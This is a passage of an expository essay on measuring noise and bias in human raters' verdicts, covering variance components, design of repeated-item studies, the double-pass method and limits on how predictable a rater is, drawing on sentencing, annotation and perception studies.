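| Rater-by-item | 0.8 |
| Occasion noise within a rater | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.0 |

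When one rater judges an item twice, both verdicts contain the same item effect, the same rater effect and the same rater-by-item effect. Only the occasion noise differs:

one rater twice = (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 4.0 = 0.825

When two raters judge the item, their verdicts have only the item effect in common:

two raters = 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.50

The gap between 0.825 and 0.50 is due to lasting differences between raters. (An ordinary correlation between one rater's first and second scores would be slightly lower than 0.825. Her general strictness is the same in every score, so it drops out, leaving 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80.)

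Now suppose that half the items contain useless padding, that padding is unrelated to merit, and that it adds one point to every rater's score. Padded items are half a point above the new average and plain items half a point below it, so padding adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the item variance. The item component rises to 2.25 and the total to 4.25:

one rater twice = (2.25 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 4.25 = 0.835

two raters = 2.25 / 4.25 = 0.529

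Both figures have improved because the raters are all making the same mistake. The model treats anything the raters have in common as a property of the item, so their shared bias counts as signal. But the verdicts have become less accurate. If the original item variance of 2.0 was all merit, merit's share of the variance in a single verdict has fallen from 50% to 47%.

The size of this effect depends on how many items have the padding. If a proportion q of the items is padded, a one-point bias adds q(1 − q) to the item variance:

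| Share of items with padding | Item variance | Correlation between two raters | Rise in average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.09 | 0.511 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.529 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.09 | 0.511 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.500 | 1.0 |

Once every producer has learned to pad their answers, the variance components are the same as before anyone did. The bias shows only in the grand mean, which has risen by a full point, and better answers could have caused the same rise.

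Real scores can also combine high agreement with low validity. Brennan (2003) gives variance components for a California science assessment in which students carried out five practical tasks and three raters scored each one. The components were 0.298 for students, 0.493 for the student-by-task interaction and 0.148 for the residual, while the raters' own components were close to zero. Two raters scoring the same task would correlate at about 0.84, yet only 32% of the variance in those scores reflects how good a student is at science tasks in general. The raters agreed because they were looking at the same work, much of which depended on the student's skill at that particular task. Nobody was biased here, but the example shows that agreement alone is weak evidence of what raters are agreeing on.

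### Giving a suspected cause a sign

A variance has no direction. It is the same whether padding adds a point or takes one away. To find the direction, a researcher adds the suspected cause to the model as a fixed effect, which means estimating the effect of that particular feature instead of treating it as one random influence among many:

verdict = grand mean + b × feature + item + rater + c × feature + rater-by-item + occasion terms + residual

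The feature is 1 if the item has it and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b is the average number of points the feature adds or subtracts, and c is how far each rater's own response to it departs from that average. In the padding example, b is +1 and c is zero for every rater. Adding the feature to the model lowers the item component from 2.25 back to 2.0, so the bias is no longer mistaken for merit.

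The variance of c shows whether raters share the bias. If b is +1 and c is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 98% of raters reward padding. If b is zero and c has a standard deviation of 8, raters have strong but conflicting tastes, like the two panel members who disagreed about bullet points. A producer who adds the feature gains b on average, or b + c if the producer knows who the rater is.

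In the sentencing study, robbers got 66 months more than fraudsters on average, and offenders with long criminal records got 42 months more than those with none. The published percentages imply that the gap between robbery and fraud varied across judges with a standard deviation of very roughly 45 months, so a few judges probably punished fraud more heavily than robbery. Offenders who pleaded guilty got six months less than those convicted at trial. Judges seem to have treated pleas much alike, since their differences on this point made up only 1.0% of the variance, less than momentary scatter could produce.

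These estimates are easy to interpret because Clancy and colleagues chose which cases had which features and balanced the features across cases. In ordinary data, b can be misleading. For example, if longer answers also tend to be more complete, b for length will include some of the effect of completeness. Comparing otherwise identical items with and without the feature avoids this.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

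If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and a rater approves an item with probability p, the variance of her verdicts on it is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. The variance thus depends on the average verdict, which complicates the analysis.

The item component changes with the mix of items. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, imagine 100 sentences that people label as plausible or implausible in perfect agreement. The standard deviation of the labels is 0.49 if 60 sentences are plausible, but 0.30 if 90 are.

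A bias can also change the amount of occasion noise. Suppose a rater approves a plain answer half the time, and padding the answer raises this to 90%. The padding makes her verdicts more biased but also more consistent, since their variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and her baseline flip rate, 2p(1 − p), falls from 50% to 18%. On a numerical scale, if her scores were well below the maximum, padding could have raised them without changing their spread.

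The usual remedy is to model the log-odds of approval, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the verdict itself. The item, rater and feature effects then add up on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and the model converts the sum into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. A feature that adds one unit raises a 50% chance of approval to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. On this scale, the scatter of a single yes-or-no verdict has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, and researchers can compare the other components with it.

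Clancy and colleagues also applied the ordinary model to the judges' yes-or-no decision on whether to imprison the offender. Cases accounted for 37% of the variance, judges for 10% and everything else for 53%. For the length of prison terms, everything else accounted for 34%. Judges may not have been less consistent about whether to imprison than about how long. Wavering between probation and a month in prison barely affects the variance in months, but it has the largest possible effect when the decision is coded as 0 or 1.

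### Two studies of labelled data

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) applied a log-odds model to the labels used to train and test AI systems, to separate item difficulty, annotators' stable tendencies, and "situational" noise caused by factors such as fatigue or distraction. Their data came from an earlier project in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each combination of label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

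The model predicted whether a label would count as an error, which in the simplest version means it differed from the group's consensus. The variance was 0.55 for items, 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for the situational component. Together these make up about 17% of the total, and the other 3.29 is the scatter of a single verdict.

The situational component does not measure occasion noise, because no annotator labelled the same pair of sentences twice. The researchers needed two observations of each label, so they coded the original label in two ways. The first coding depended only on whether the label matched the consensus. The second also depended on whether the annotator later accepted her own explanation. If her label matched the consensus but she rejected the explanation, the label counted as correct in the first coding and as an error in the second. The 0.05 therefore reflects a difference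 between two definitions of error. Whether an annotator later accepts her own explanation is some evidence of how stable her thinking was, but she might reject a clumsy explanation and still choose the same label.

Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in these data comes mainly from stable differences between people, but their main evidence may mostly reflect how strictly people check explanations rather than how they label sentences. Their analysis counted a label as an error if the annotator later rejected her own explanation. The variance was 1.41 between annotators and almost zero between items, but the same person wrote and checked each explanation. When the researchers separated the two roles, the variance was 1.16 between checkers, 0.02 between writers and 0.94 between items. Four annotators are also very few for estimating a variance between people. The researchers recommend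 collecting repeated judgments and say that datasets with enough structure for a full decomposition are rare.

Kejriwal and colleagues audited two tests of common sense for AI systems. For one of them, six annotators judged statements about everyday situations in multiple-choice and true-or-false formats. They reported that pattern noise was much larger than level noise. However, they first measured pattern noise as the standard deviation of the statements' average labels. In generalizability theory this is the item component, which is large simply because some statements are true and others false. They recognised that this measure would not be zero even if everyone agreed, and proposed using the standard deviation of the disagreement on each statement instead. But that is zero whenever annotators disagree equally about every statement, even if they disagree a lot.

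Stable pattern noise and occasion noise are both in what the audit calls the residual. The published figures allow a rough division along the usual lines:

| Source | Share of variance across the eight sets of labels |
|---|---|
| Statements | 67–73% |
| Annotators' average labels | under 2% in seven sets, 11% in one |
| Everything else | 20–31% |

The residual has a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.27, while that of level noise is below 0.07 in all but one set. The annotators approved similar numbers of statements but disagreed about which ones. The article describes the residual and level noise as roughly equal, but it compares the variance of the residual with the standard deviation of level noise.

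For the other test, 244 online workers labelled 2,000 short sentences such as "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible, with five workers per sentence. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and they split three to two on 254. Two randomly chosen workers would therefore disagree about 18% of the time. No worker saw the same sentence twice, so the disagreement could come from lasting differences between people, from occasion noise or from both, as with the insurance underwriters.

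### Small components and large gains

Decomposing the variation in repeated verdicts shows how much is occasion noise, how much comes from lasting differences between raters, and how much is common to all raters. Exploitable bias can be in the common part, where it is mixed with merit, or in the lasting differences, if producers know who will judge them. Including a suspected cause as a fixed effect gives an estimate of the size and sign of its effect, but only if someone recorded that cause. Variance components don't show whether a producer controls the cause or whether it ought to affect the verdict.

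The size of a component is also a poor guide to how much a producer can gain from it. In the sentencing study, a guilty plea moved the average sentence three months below the midpoint between the two groups, and a conviction at trial moved it three months above. In years, that contributes 0.25², or about 0.06, to a total variance of around 34 years squared. The plea therefore accounts for about 0.2% of the variance, and an analyst looking for the main sources of disparity would reasonably ignore it. But defendants choose how to plead, and the difference between the two choices averaged six months in prison. Many people would defend a discount for pleading guilty, and an essay by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2021), stresses that the case descriptions contained only relevant information.

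## How should a repeated-item study be designed?

Estimating baseline flip rates and occasion noise requires showing raters the same items again. Researchers have to decide which items to repeat, how to hide the repeats, how long to wait before repeating them, how many repeats to collect and what to keep identical. Getting any of these choices wrong can make raters look more or less consistent than they are.

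### Choosing and hiding the repeats

The repeated items should be a random sample of the items the researchers want to draw conclusions about, because raters change their verdicts far more often on borderline items than on clear ones. If borderline items are rare, researchers can repeat extra ones and then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose a fifth of all items are borderline, and raters change 30% of their verdicts on those and 5% on the rest. A study that repeats 50 items of each kind would find that about 17.5% of verdicts change. Weighting corrects this to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, which is the rate across all items.

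Researchers shouldn't use the first verdicts to choose which items to repeat. If they repeat only the answers a rater rejected, her verdicts can only stay the same or become more favorable, even if nothing about her has changed.

Raters who recognise a repeat may copy their earlier verdict, so researchers usually separate the two showings with other items. In the second experiment in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012), people chose between gambles, and at least 107 other choices came between two showings of the same choice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters scored how similar two AI answers were, and judged at least 12 other items before seeing a repeat. Gambles that differ only in their prizes and probabilities are easy to confuse, but a rater may remember an answer with a good joke for weeks. After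 the last session, researchers can show raters a mix of repeated and unused items, ask which they had seen before, and check whether they were more consistent on the items they recognised.

### How long to wait

If raters see an item again too soon, they remember their first verdict, and the flip rate comes out too low. After too long an interval, they may have changed their minds or their standards, so the flip rate includes that change as well as noise. Few researchers seem to have considered this. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers on language data that reported self-agreement figures. Of these, 15 didn't give enough information to determine the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session.

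Two of the 56 papers compared different intervals between the first and repeat ratings. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) had annotators link the characters of Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations, and later repeat the task. They measured consistency with an F-score, calculated as twice the number of links common to both versions divided by the total number of links in the two. It was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month, so the inconsistency roughly tripled. The paper does not report how many annotators or sentences these figures came from.

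Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked online workers to rate words and short phrases from negative to positive on a nine-point scale. The workers rated 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. They gave a different rating the second time in 37% of cases, and those ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. Here too, inconsistency increased with the time between ratings.

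Either fading memory or changing standards could explain both results. Neither study measured what people remembered, and neither reports assigning the intervals at random. A better study would randomly assign each item to be repeated after a day, two weeks or two months. If the flip rate rises and then levels off, the early rise was probably due to fading memory, and the later rate is the better estimate of the baseline. If it is still rising at two months, the raters' standards are probably changing.

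Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks, partly because of these two studies. That is a reasonable default for short texts, but the best interval depends on the material. Fingerprint examiners, for example, were almost as consistent after seven months as after a few days.

### Why repeats are not independent draws

The formula for the chance of a reversal, 2p(1 − p), assumes that each verdict is independent of the one before. Sanborn and colleagues review evidence suggesting that human judgments often aren't independent. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds without any feedback, and one participant did this 1,000 times. The errors were correlated over long stretches, so someone who was pressing too slowly tended to keep doing so for a while. The changes from one press to the next were also heavy-tailed, meaning that most were small but a few were far larger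 than a bell curve would predict. The most extreme changes were about five standard deviations from the average, compared with three under a bell curve.

Most of this evidence comes from numerical estimates made seconds apart, and the same patterns are harder to detect in yes-or-no choices. But if verdicts given close together tend to have similar errors, repeats within one session will understate how much a rater varies from day to day. Suppose a rater's scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 6 over many days, and the errors in two scores from the same session have a correlation of 0.5. The average squared difference between two such scores is 2 × 36 × (1 − 0.5) = 36. Researchers who treat the scores as independent will halve this to get a variance of 18 and report a standard deviation of 4.2 instead of 6.

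When the noise has heavy tails, a small study will usually miss the rare large changes and underestimate the noise, but a study that happens to catch one may overestimate it.

*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives an imaginary example in which repeating a question within a block (a batch of questions answered together) produces very different results from repeating it across blocks. One person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, choosing A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other 12. The two answers never differ within a block, whereas they would differ in 48% of blocks if they were independent, with a 60% chance of B each time. Answers from two different blocks chosen at random differ 51% of the time.

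### Separating drift and learning from noise

The person in Birnbaum's example changed their mind once and then kept the new view, which is drift rather than occasion noise. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record when each rater judged each item and in what order.

A rater's general severity can drift over time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, proposes a model for people who grade exams over several hours or days. The model gives each grader a separate severity for each period, such as a day. The severity in each period follows a bell curve centred on the severity in the period before. The curve is wider for graders who drift more, and its width is close to zero for a steady grader. Each grader has to judge several items in every period, because a single low score could reflect a weak essay rather than a severe grader.

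Raters may also judge an item differently because they have seen it before. A second showing always comes later than the first, so a change in the average verdict could be due to either familiarity or the passage of time. Adding some new items to the second session separates the two, provided that the researchers choose at random which items are new and which are repeats. Suppose a rater's scores average 62 in the first session. In the second, they average 60 for new items and 61 for repeats. She has become two points stricter, and having seen an item before adds one point. The researchers can estimate both effects together:

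verdict = item + rater + a × session + b × seen before + c × position in session + residual

In this example, a is −2 and b is +1, and c measures any trend within a session, such as growing stricter as she tires. After the model accounts for these average effects, the remaining differences between a rater's repeated verdicts are a better measure of her noise. Learning does not explain all inconsistency. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment that controlled for learning and still found a substantial number of changes between the 11th and 12th showings of the same choices.

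### Telling a changed preference from a slip

The model above deals with changes in a rater's average, but she may also change her mind about a single item. True-and-error models, which grew out of a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, can be used to separate such changes from errors if the study repeats items both within and between blocks. They assume that a person's underlying preference stays the same within a block but may change between blocks, so contradictory answers within a block must be due to error.

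Let p be the share of blocks in which the person really prefers B to A, and let e be the chance of an error in any one answer, which the model assumes is below 50%. If the question comes up twice in each block, the possible patterns have these probabilities:

B both times = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

A both times = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

one of each = 2e(1 − e)

The last formula does not contain p, so contradictions within blocks are enough to estimate the error rate. The other two patterns then show how often the person really preferred each option.

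Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate this with imaginary people who choose between two gambles, one of which is better by any sensible standard. Each of 20 blocks contains two very similar versions of the choice, with the better gamble first in one and second in the other.

| | Jane | Joe | Jake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better gamble both times | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Chose the worse gamble both times | 2 | 4 | 2 |
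| Chose the first gamble both times | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Chose the second gamble both times | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Jane and Joe chose the worse gamble about equally often, in 33% and 30% of their answers. But Jane contradicted herself in 9 of the 20 blocks, or 45%. If each answer has an independent chance e of being an error, solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.45 gives an error rate of 34%. Someone who always preferred the better gamble but made this many errors would choose the worse one both times in about 12% of the blocks (0.34²), or 2.3 of the 20. Jane did so in two, so her answers show no sign that she ever really preferred the worse gamble.

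Joe contradicted himself in four blocks, which gives an error rate of 11%. Random errors at that rate would lead him to choose the worse gamble twice in an average of about 0.25 blocks, but he did so in four. Under the model, he actually preferred the worse gamble in an estimated 24% of the blocks.

Birnbaum and Bahra use Jake's answers to show that data can refute the model. He contradicted himself in 16 blocks, but errors alone should produce contradictions in fewer than half of the blocks. Errors should also produce contradictions equally often in both directions, but 14 of his 16 went the same way. In those 14 blocks he chose whichever gamble came first, which a bias towards the first option would also produce.

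The real participants often repeated the same mistake. Of the 102 students in the two experiments, 67 chose the worse gamble on both versions more often than they chose the better one on both. Random error can't explain this result, and Birnbaum had designed such choices to mislead people in this way.

Researchers disagree about how often people's underlying preferences change. Birnbaum reports that in earlier experiments with Bahra, some people reversed all 20 of their choices between blocks, which would be extremely unlikely if the answers were independent. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) adds that people reverse fewer choices between blocks that are close together in time, and models preferences as drifting gradually. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) objects that Birnbaum's statistical tests for such changes have an unknown false-alarm rate, and that the results do not replicate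 within the same participant. Birnbaum disputes both points.

In the model, "error" includes more than accidental mistakes. If a rater finds two answers almost equally good and reverses her verdict an hour later because she weighed them differently, one of the two verdicts counts as an error. This matters little for measuring occasion noise, which includes both errors and preferences that shift back and forth from day to day. Only a lasting change in preferences needs to be removed.

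### How many items and repeats

To estimate a flip rate f to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a study needs about this many repeated items:

number of items = 4f(1 − f) / m²

If raters change about 25% of their verdicts, 75 repeated items give an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and 300 items reduce the margin to five. For numerical scores, judging 50 items twice gives the standard deviation of the noise to within about 20%, and judging 200 items twice gives it to within about 10%. The estimates for numerical scores assume that the noise follows a bell curve, so heavy-tailed noise requires more items.

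Repeating more items is usually better than repeating the same items more often. If raters must judge every item once anyway, each extra verdict provides one new comparison, whether it is the second verdict on an item not yet repeated or the third on one already repeated. But items differ in how close they are to the borderline, so repeating more of them gives a more representative average. Raters are also more likely to recognise an item on its third showing than on its second.

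The repeats should come from several raters, in case some are more consistent than others, although Abercrombie and colleagues found little difference among theirs.

Separating errors from changed preferences takes at least four showings of each item, two in each of two sessions, and studying one person takes far more. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, simulated people who answered three questions twice per block. An analysis that pooled 15 people with 12 blocks each was about as accurate as analysing people separately with 24 blocks each. Most rating projects could not ask for even 12 blocks, so they should pool their raters and report averages for the group.

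### What must stay identical

A repeat measures the baseline only if the item is presented identically, with the same wording, formatting, instructions, rating scale and order of options. The items just before it will normally be different, and they can also influence the verdict. Putting the items in random order prevents this influence from consistently favouring one kind of item.

Researchers sometimes reverse the order of two answers when they repeat a pair, partly to keep raters from recognizing it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight raters each judged three pairs a second time, always with the answers reversed. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, for similarity of form in 18 and for similarity of meaning in 19, and no score changed by more than one point out of five. The researchers conclude that the raters were consistent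 despite the reversal. This is fair, since reversing the order is unlikely to have made them more consistent.

But nobody can tell how many of the eight changes in overall similarity were due to the new order. The order may have made little difference here, because two answers are equally similar whichever comes first, but it could matter a great deal in a study of which answer people prefer. Keeping the original order for half the repeats, chosen at random, would have given an estimate of how often verdicts change anyway, although 24 repeats are too few for a good one.

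The same design works for any feature that might bias raters. To test padding, researchers make a plain and a padded version of every answer and assign each answer at random to one of four groups. Suppose the scores change as follows:

| First showing | Second showing | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +1 |
| Padded | Padded | +1 |
| Plain | Padded | +7 |
| Padded | Plain | −5 |

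The identical repeats show that scores rose by one point between showings for reasons unrelated to padding. The third group's change of +7 is this rise plus the effect of padding, and the fourth group's change of −5 is the rise minus that effect. Half the difference between the two changes is 6, so padding adds six points. If the researchers had always shown the plain version first and had no identical repeats, they would have estimated the effect at seven points.

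For yes-or-no verdicts, the baseline flip rate is how often a rater changes her verdict on identical repeats. Suppose she approves an answer 70% of the time when it is plain and 80% when it is padded, and her verdicts are independent. She will change her verdict on 42% of identical plain repeats and 32% of identical padded ones, an average of 37%. When she sees one plain version and one padded version, she will change it 38% of the time. Without the baseline, all 38% might be attributed to padding, which raised the flip rate by only one percentage point.

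If two versions have approval probabilities p₁ and p₂, the flip rate between them is (p₁ − p₂)² higher than the average flip rate when each version is repeated unchanged. A ten-percentage-point shift in approval therefore adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, so researchers should also compare the approval rates, which requires a separate calculation of how many items they need.

Raters may still remember the first version and give the second a similar score, which would make padding seem to matter less than it does. Researchers can check for this by comparing the average first scores of padded and plain answers. Because they assigned the versions at random, this difference also estimates the effect of padding, and memory of another version cannot have influenced it. If it is clearly larger than the estimate from the repeats, the raters probably remembered the first version.

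## How much of a rater's verdict could be predicted from the item?

An optimizer can steer a rater's verdicts only if they depend in some regular way on something it controls. It can find this pattern by trial and error, without understanding the rater. If a rater judged every answer by tossing a coin, there would be no pattern to find. Self-agreement, or how often a rater gives the same verdict when shown the same item again, therefore limits how well anyone could predict the rater's verdicts from the items alone. Perception researchers have long had a method for working out that limit.

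### The double-pass method

Researchers show an observer a set of stimuli and later show the same set again, usually in a different order. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012) credits the method mainly to a 1988 vision study by Burgess and Colborne and also cites earlier work by Green.

In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, Neri (2018) used the double-pass method with very simple images. Observers saw two patterns, each made of 13 vertical bars of random brightness, for a twentieth of a second. The middle bar of one pattern was made brighter, and observers had to say which pattern it was in. In the double-pass blocks, the last 25 trials repeated the first 25 in shuffled order. The brightness of the bars was the same both times, so a changed answer had to come from inside the observer.

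The standard model gives each trial a decision value, and the observer answers correctly if it is above zero:

decision value = d + stimulus variation + internal noise

Here d is the average advantage that the extra brightness gives to the right answer. The stimulus variation is the help or hindrance from the random bars, which is identical on both passes, and researchers set its standard deviation to 1. The internal noise is new on every showing, and its standard deviation, γ, is what they want to know. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve,

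accuracy = Φ(d / √(1 + γ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Accuracy alone can't reveal γ. An observer with no internal noise and a d of 0.67 is right 75% of the time, and so is one with a γ of 1 and a d of 0.95. But the noiseless observer repeats every answer, while the noisy one repeats only 74%. Self-agreement isn't enough by itself either, because even a noisy observer is consistent about obvious stimuli. With γ fixed at 1, the model gives these results:

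| Accuracy | Self-agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 74% |
| 90% | 86% |

The two measurements together determine d and γ. They also show whether mistakes recur. If an observer were right 75% of the time and her mistakes were unrelated to the stimulus, she would be wrong on both passes in about 6% of trials (0.25²). With a γ of 1, the figure is 12%, because some patterns of bars mislead her both times.

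Burgess and Colborne found a γ of about 0.75. A later review by Neri, summarised by Diependaele and colleagues, found an average of 1.35 across a wide range of perceptual tasks and about 0.8 for the simplest ones. The stimulus accounts for 1 / (1 + γ²) of the variation in the decision value, which is 64% for Burgess and Colborne's task and 35% for a γ of 1.35. In the experiments with bars, the noise increased when the contrast was low, so it isn't a fixed trait of the observer.

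The estimates depend on the model, which treats all internal noise as if it entered just before the choice. Neri considers this a good enough approximation for simple perceptual tasks, and found that replacing the bell curve with other plausible shapes made little difference.

The method also works for social judgments with no right answer. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021), 20 French speakers heard pairs of meaningless words whose pitch, loudness and speed a computer had varied at random. In one session they chose the voice that sounded more certain, and in another the one that sounded more dishonest. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs without telling the listeners, who gave the same answer both times for 69.9% of the repeated pairs when judging certainty and 66.3% when judging honesty. The researchers converted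 these figures to γ, allowing for any tendency to favour the first or second voice, and got averages of 1.05 and 1.22. These judgments were about as noisy as those in many tasks where people look for a faint pattern.

### The limits on prediction

For a choice between two options, self-agreement limits prediction even without a model of the noise. Suppose a rater has a fixed probability of choosing each option for a given item, and let m be the larger probability. The best prediction is the option she favours, which is right with probability m. Her self-agreement on the item is m² + (1 − m)².

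Now average over many items. If her overall self-agreement is x, the best possible predictor is right at least x of the time and at most

(1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2

of the time. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, used these limits to judge how well a model could be expected to match human choices.

The lower limit follows from subtracting an item's self-agreement from m, which gives (1 − m)(2m − 1). This difference is never negative, because m lies between 0.5 and 1, and it is zero only when m is 0.5 or 1. The best predictor therefore does better than x unless every item is either a coin toss or a certainty.

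The upper limit comes from solving x = m² + (1 − m)² for m, which gives the predictor's success rate if m is the same for every item. Differences between items can only lower that rate. The solution for m contains a square root, which rises more slowly as x increases, so a gain in self-agreement on some items adds less to m than an equal loss on others subtracts.

The raters who labelled disputed texts repeated 74.2% of their labels. Very different sets of items could produce that figure:

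| Items | Self-agreement | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 48.4% certainties, 51.6% coin tosses | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| All items alike, with the favoured verdict given 84.8% of the time | 74.2% | 84.8% |

Some of those labelling tasks had three options instead of two, which would raise the upper limit by about a point.

Showing each item four times can distinguish these cases, because the rater would split two against two on 19% of the items in the mixed set, but on only 10% if all the items were alike. Showing each item twice isn't enough. Counting how often three verdicts all agree doesn't help either, because that follows from how often two agree.

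The difference matters because an optimizer can choose which items to produce. If the verdict is certain for 48% of items, the optimizer can look for the ones that are certain to win and produce more like them. If all the items are alike, none wins more than 85% of the time, and the optimizer would need a new kind of item to do better. Average predictability is therefore a poor measure of how far an optimizer could shift a rater's verdicts.

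The limits above apply to predicting one known rater. A producer who doesn't know who will judge the item can predict only the verdict most raters would give, so the relevant figure is how often two different raters agree. For the disputed texts this was 66.7%, which gives limits of about 67% and 79%. The calculation also assumes that a rater's two verdicts are independent apart from the item's influence. If she remembers her first answer, or is in the same mood both times, her self-agreement and the limits calculated from it will be too high.

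Predictors can come close to the limits, at least in simple tasks. In Neri's 2015 experiments, people looked for a faint striped patch in several kinds of visual noise. He used each person's past choices to estimate which parts of the image counted for or against the patch, then predicted individual choices by adding up that evidence. The accuracy of these predictions generally fell within the range possible for the best predictor. No single version of the model could explain the results for every kind of noise, but the predictions were still good within each kind.

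### Predictable verdicts are often correct

If an expert never made mistakes, anyone who knew the right answers could predict every verdict. High predictability is therefore not a sign of bias, and a study of word recognition suggests how much predictability can come from sound judgment.

Diependaele and colleagues analysed data from 39 people who decided whether strings of letters were real Dutch words. The 50th block of 500 strings repeated the first, for most people several weeks and more than 20,000 decisions later. They calculated that even the best possible model could explain only 83% to 91% of the verdicts. Across the whole project, participants were right about 84% of the words and 94% of the non-words, which were equally common. Always predicting the correct answer would therefore have matched about 89% of their verdicts. A predictor who also knew which strings reliably fool people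 could improve on that by only roughly two percentage points.

Goupil and colleagues had found from listeners' choices that voices sounded more certain when the pitch fell towards the end of the word, syllables began louder and the speech was faster. They then altered the same original recordings to have this pattern or its opposite, at three strengths, and played them to other listeners. Ratings of certainty followed the pattern, and stronger versions had a larger effect. When asking about honesty, the researchers told listeners that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, and people then interpreted the same voices in different ways.

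The listeners may have been right to use these cues, because people who are unsure often speak more slowly and with rising pitch. The cues mislead when a speaker who is guessing imitates someone who knows. Predicting from past verdicts was enough to find the cues, but we can't tell whether the resulting shift is a bias without knowing whether the speaker was certain.

### How much of the error is systematic?

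When the right answer is known, researchers can also use repeated trials to divide a person's errors into random and systematic parts. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) did this with a card game in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. Each "card" was a tilted striped pattern, and each deck favoured a different angle. Participants saw up to 16 cards at about three a second and then said which of two or three decks they had come from. The decks' angles overlapped, so even an ideal player who combined all the evidence correctly would sometimes be wrong. The researchers measured how far participants' choices departed from the ideal player's.

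In two preliminary experiments, the researchers attributed 89% and 96% of the departures to inference, meaning how people interpreted and combined the cards. Poor eyesight could not explain the departures. Participants could distinguish angles about 2.4 degrees apart when they judged only the last card, but eyesight would account for their errors in the full game only if they needed a difference of about 21 degrees. Slips in the final response could not explain the departures either, because the departures became more serious as the number of cards grew, and such slips would not.

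In the third experiment, 20 people played with sequences of 4, 8 or 12 cards, and the researchers analysed the choices of 18 of these people. Each sequence was later repeated exactly, and no participant reported noticing. A systematic error, such as ignoring the early cards, makes a person more likely to choose the same way both times, whereas random imprecision does not. The researchers fitted a model with both kinds of error to the pairs of choices. The model did not need a list of possible biases, because it counted any stable response to a sequence as systematic. Systematic deviations made up 33% of the total with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was random, nearly all of it imprecision in the inference.

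The researchers also repeated each sequence with the cards shuffled. The order makes no difference to an ideal player, but people agreed with their earlier choices less often on shuffled sequences than on exact repeats. They gave too much weight to the last few cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal. These two habits accounted for 72% of the systematic deviations with two decks and 46% with three.

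A dealer who wanted players to name the wrong deck could therefore put the misleading cards last. The dealer controls the order, and the order has no bearing on the right answer, so its effect on players is an exploitable bias, even though most of their error was random. The one-third share comes from sequences that the researchers drew at random, and it would presumably be larger for sequences arranged to mislead. It may also be different for people reading essays or comparing chatbot answers, where there is more time and less agreement about the ideal verdict.

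### Random to whom?

The random two-thirds can't be predicted from the cards. Someone with information that isn't on the cards might predict some of it, just as a lawyer with a weather forecast could predict some of the variation in a judge's sentences.

Suppose a rater approves a certain answer 90% of the time in the morning and 30% of the time in the afternoon, and that she is equally likely to see it at either time. Overall she approves it 60% of the time. What a producer can achieve depends on what the producer knows and controls:

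| The producer | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows only the answer | Predicts her verdict correctly 60% of the time |
| Also knows the time of day | Predicts it correctly 80% of the time |
| Chooses the time of day | Gets approval 90% of the time |

If researchers showed her the answer twice at random times, her self-agreement would be 52%, and the formula would give an upper limit of 60% on prediction accuracy. A producer who knows the time of day can exceed that limit, because it applies only to predictors who know nothing except what the two showings had in common. If the researchers always repeated the answer at the same time of day as the first showing, her self-agreement would be 70%, and the upper limit would rise to 82%.

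An analyst who looks at the wrong feature of the item can also mistake a rater's rule for random scatter. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, asked 201 people online to say which of two jars some coloured balls had come from. In one version, a rare colour made up 20% of the balls in one jar and 10% in the other. A single rare ball among ten is evidence for the jar with fewer of them, but some people seemed to follow a simpler rule based on whether they had seen a rare ball at all. When the researchers plotted choices against the strength of the evidence, people who used such rules looked more variable than those who weighed the evidence in a more sophisticated but badly calibrated way. Someone who knew the rule could predict much of that apparent variability.

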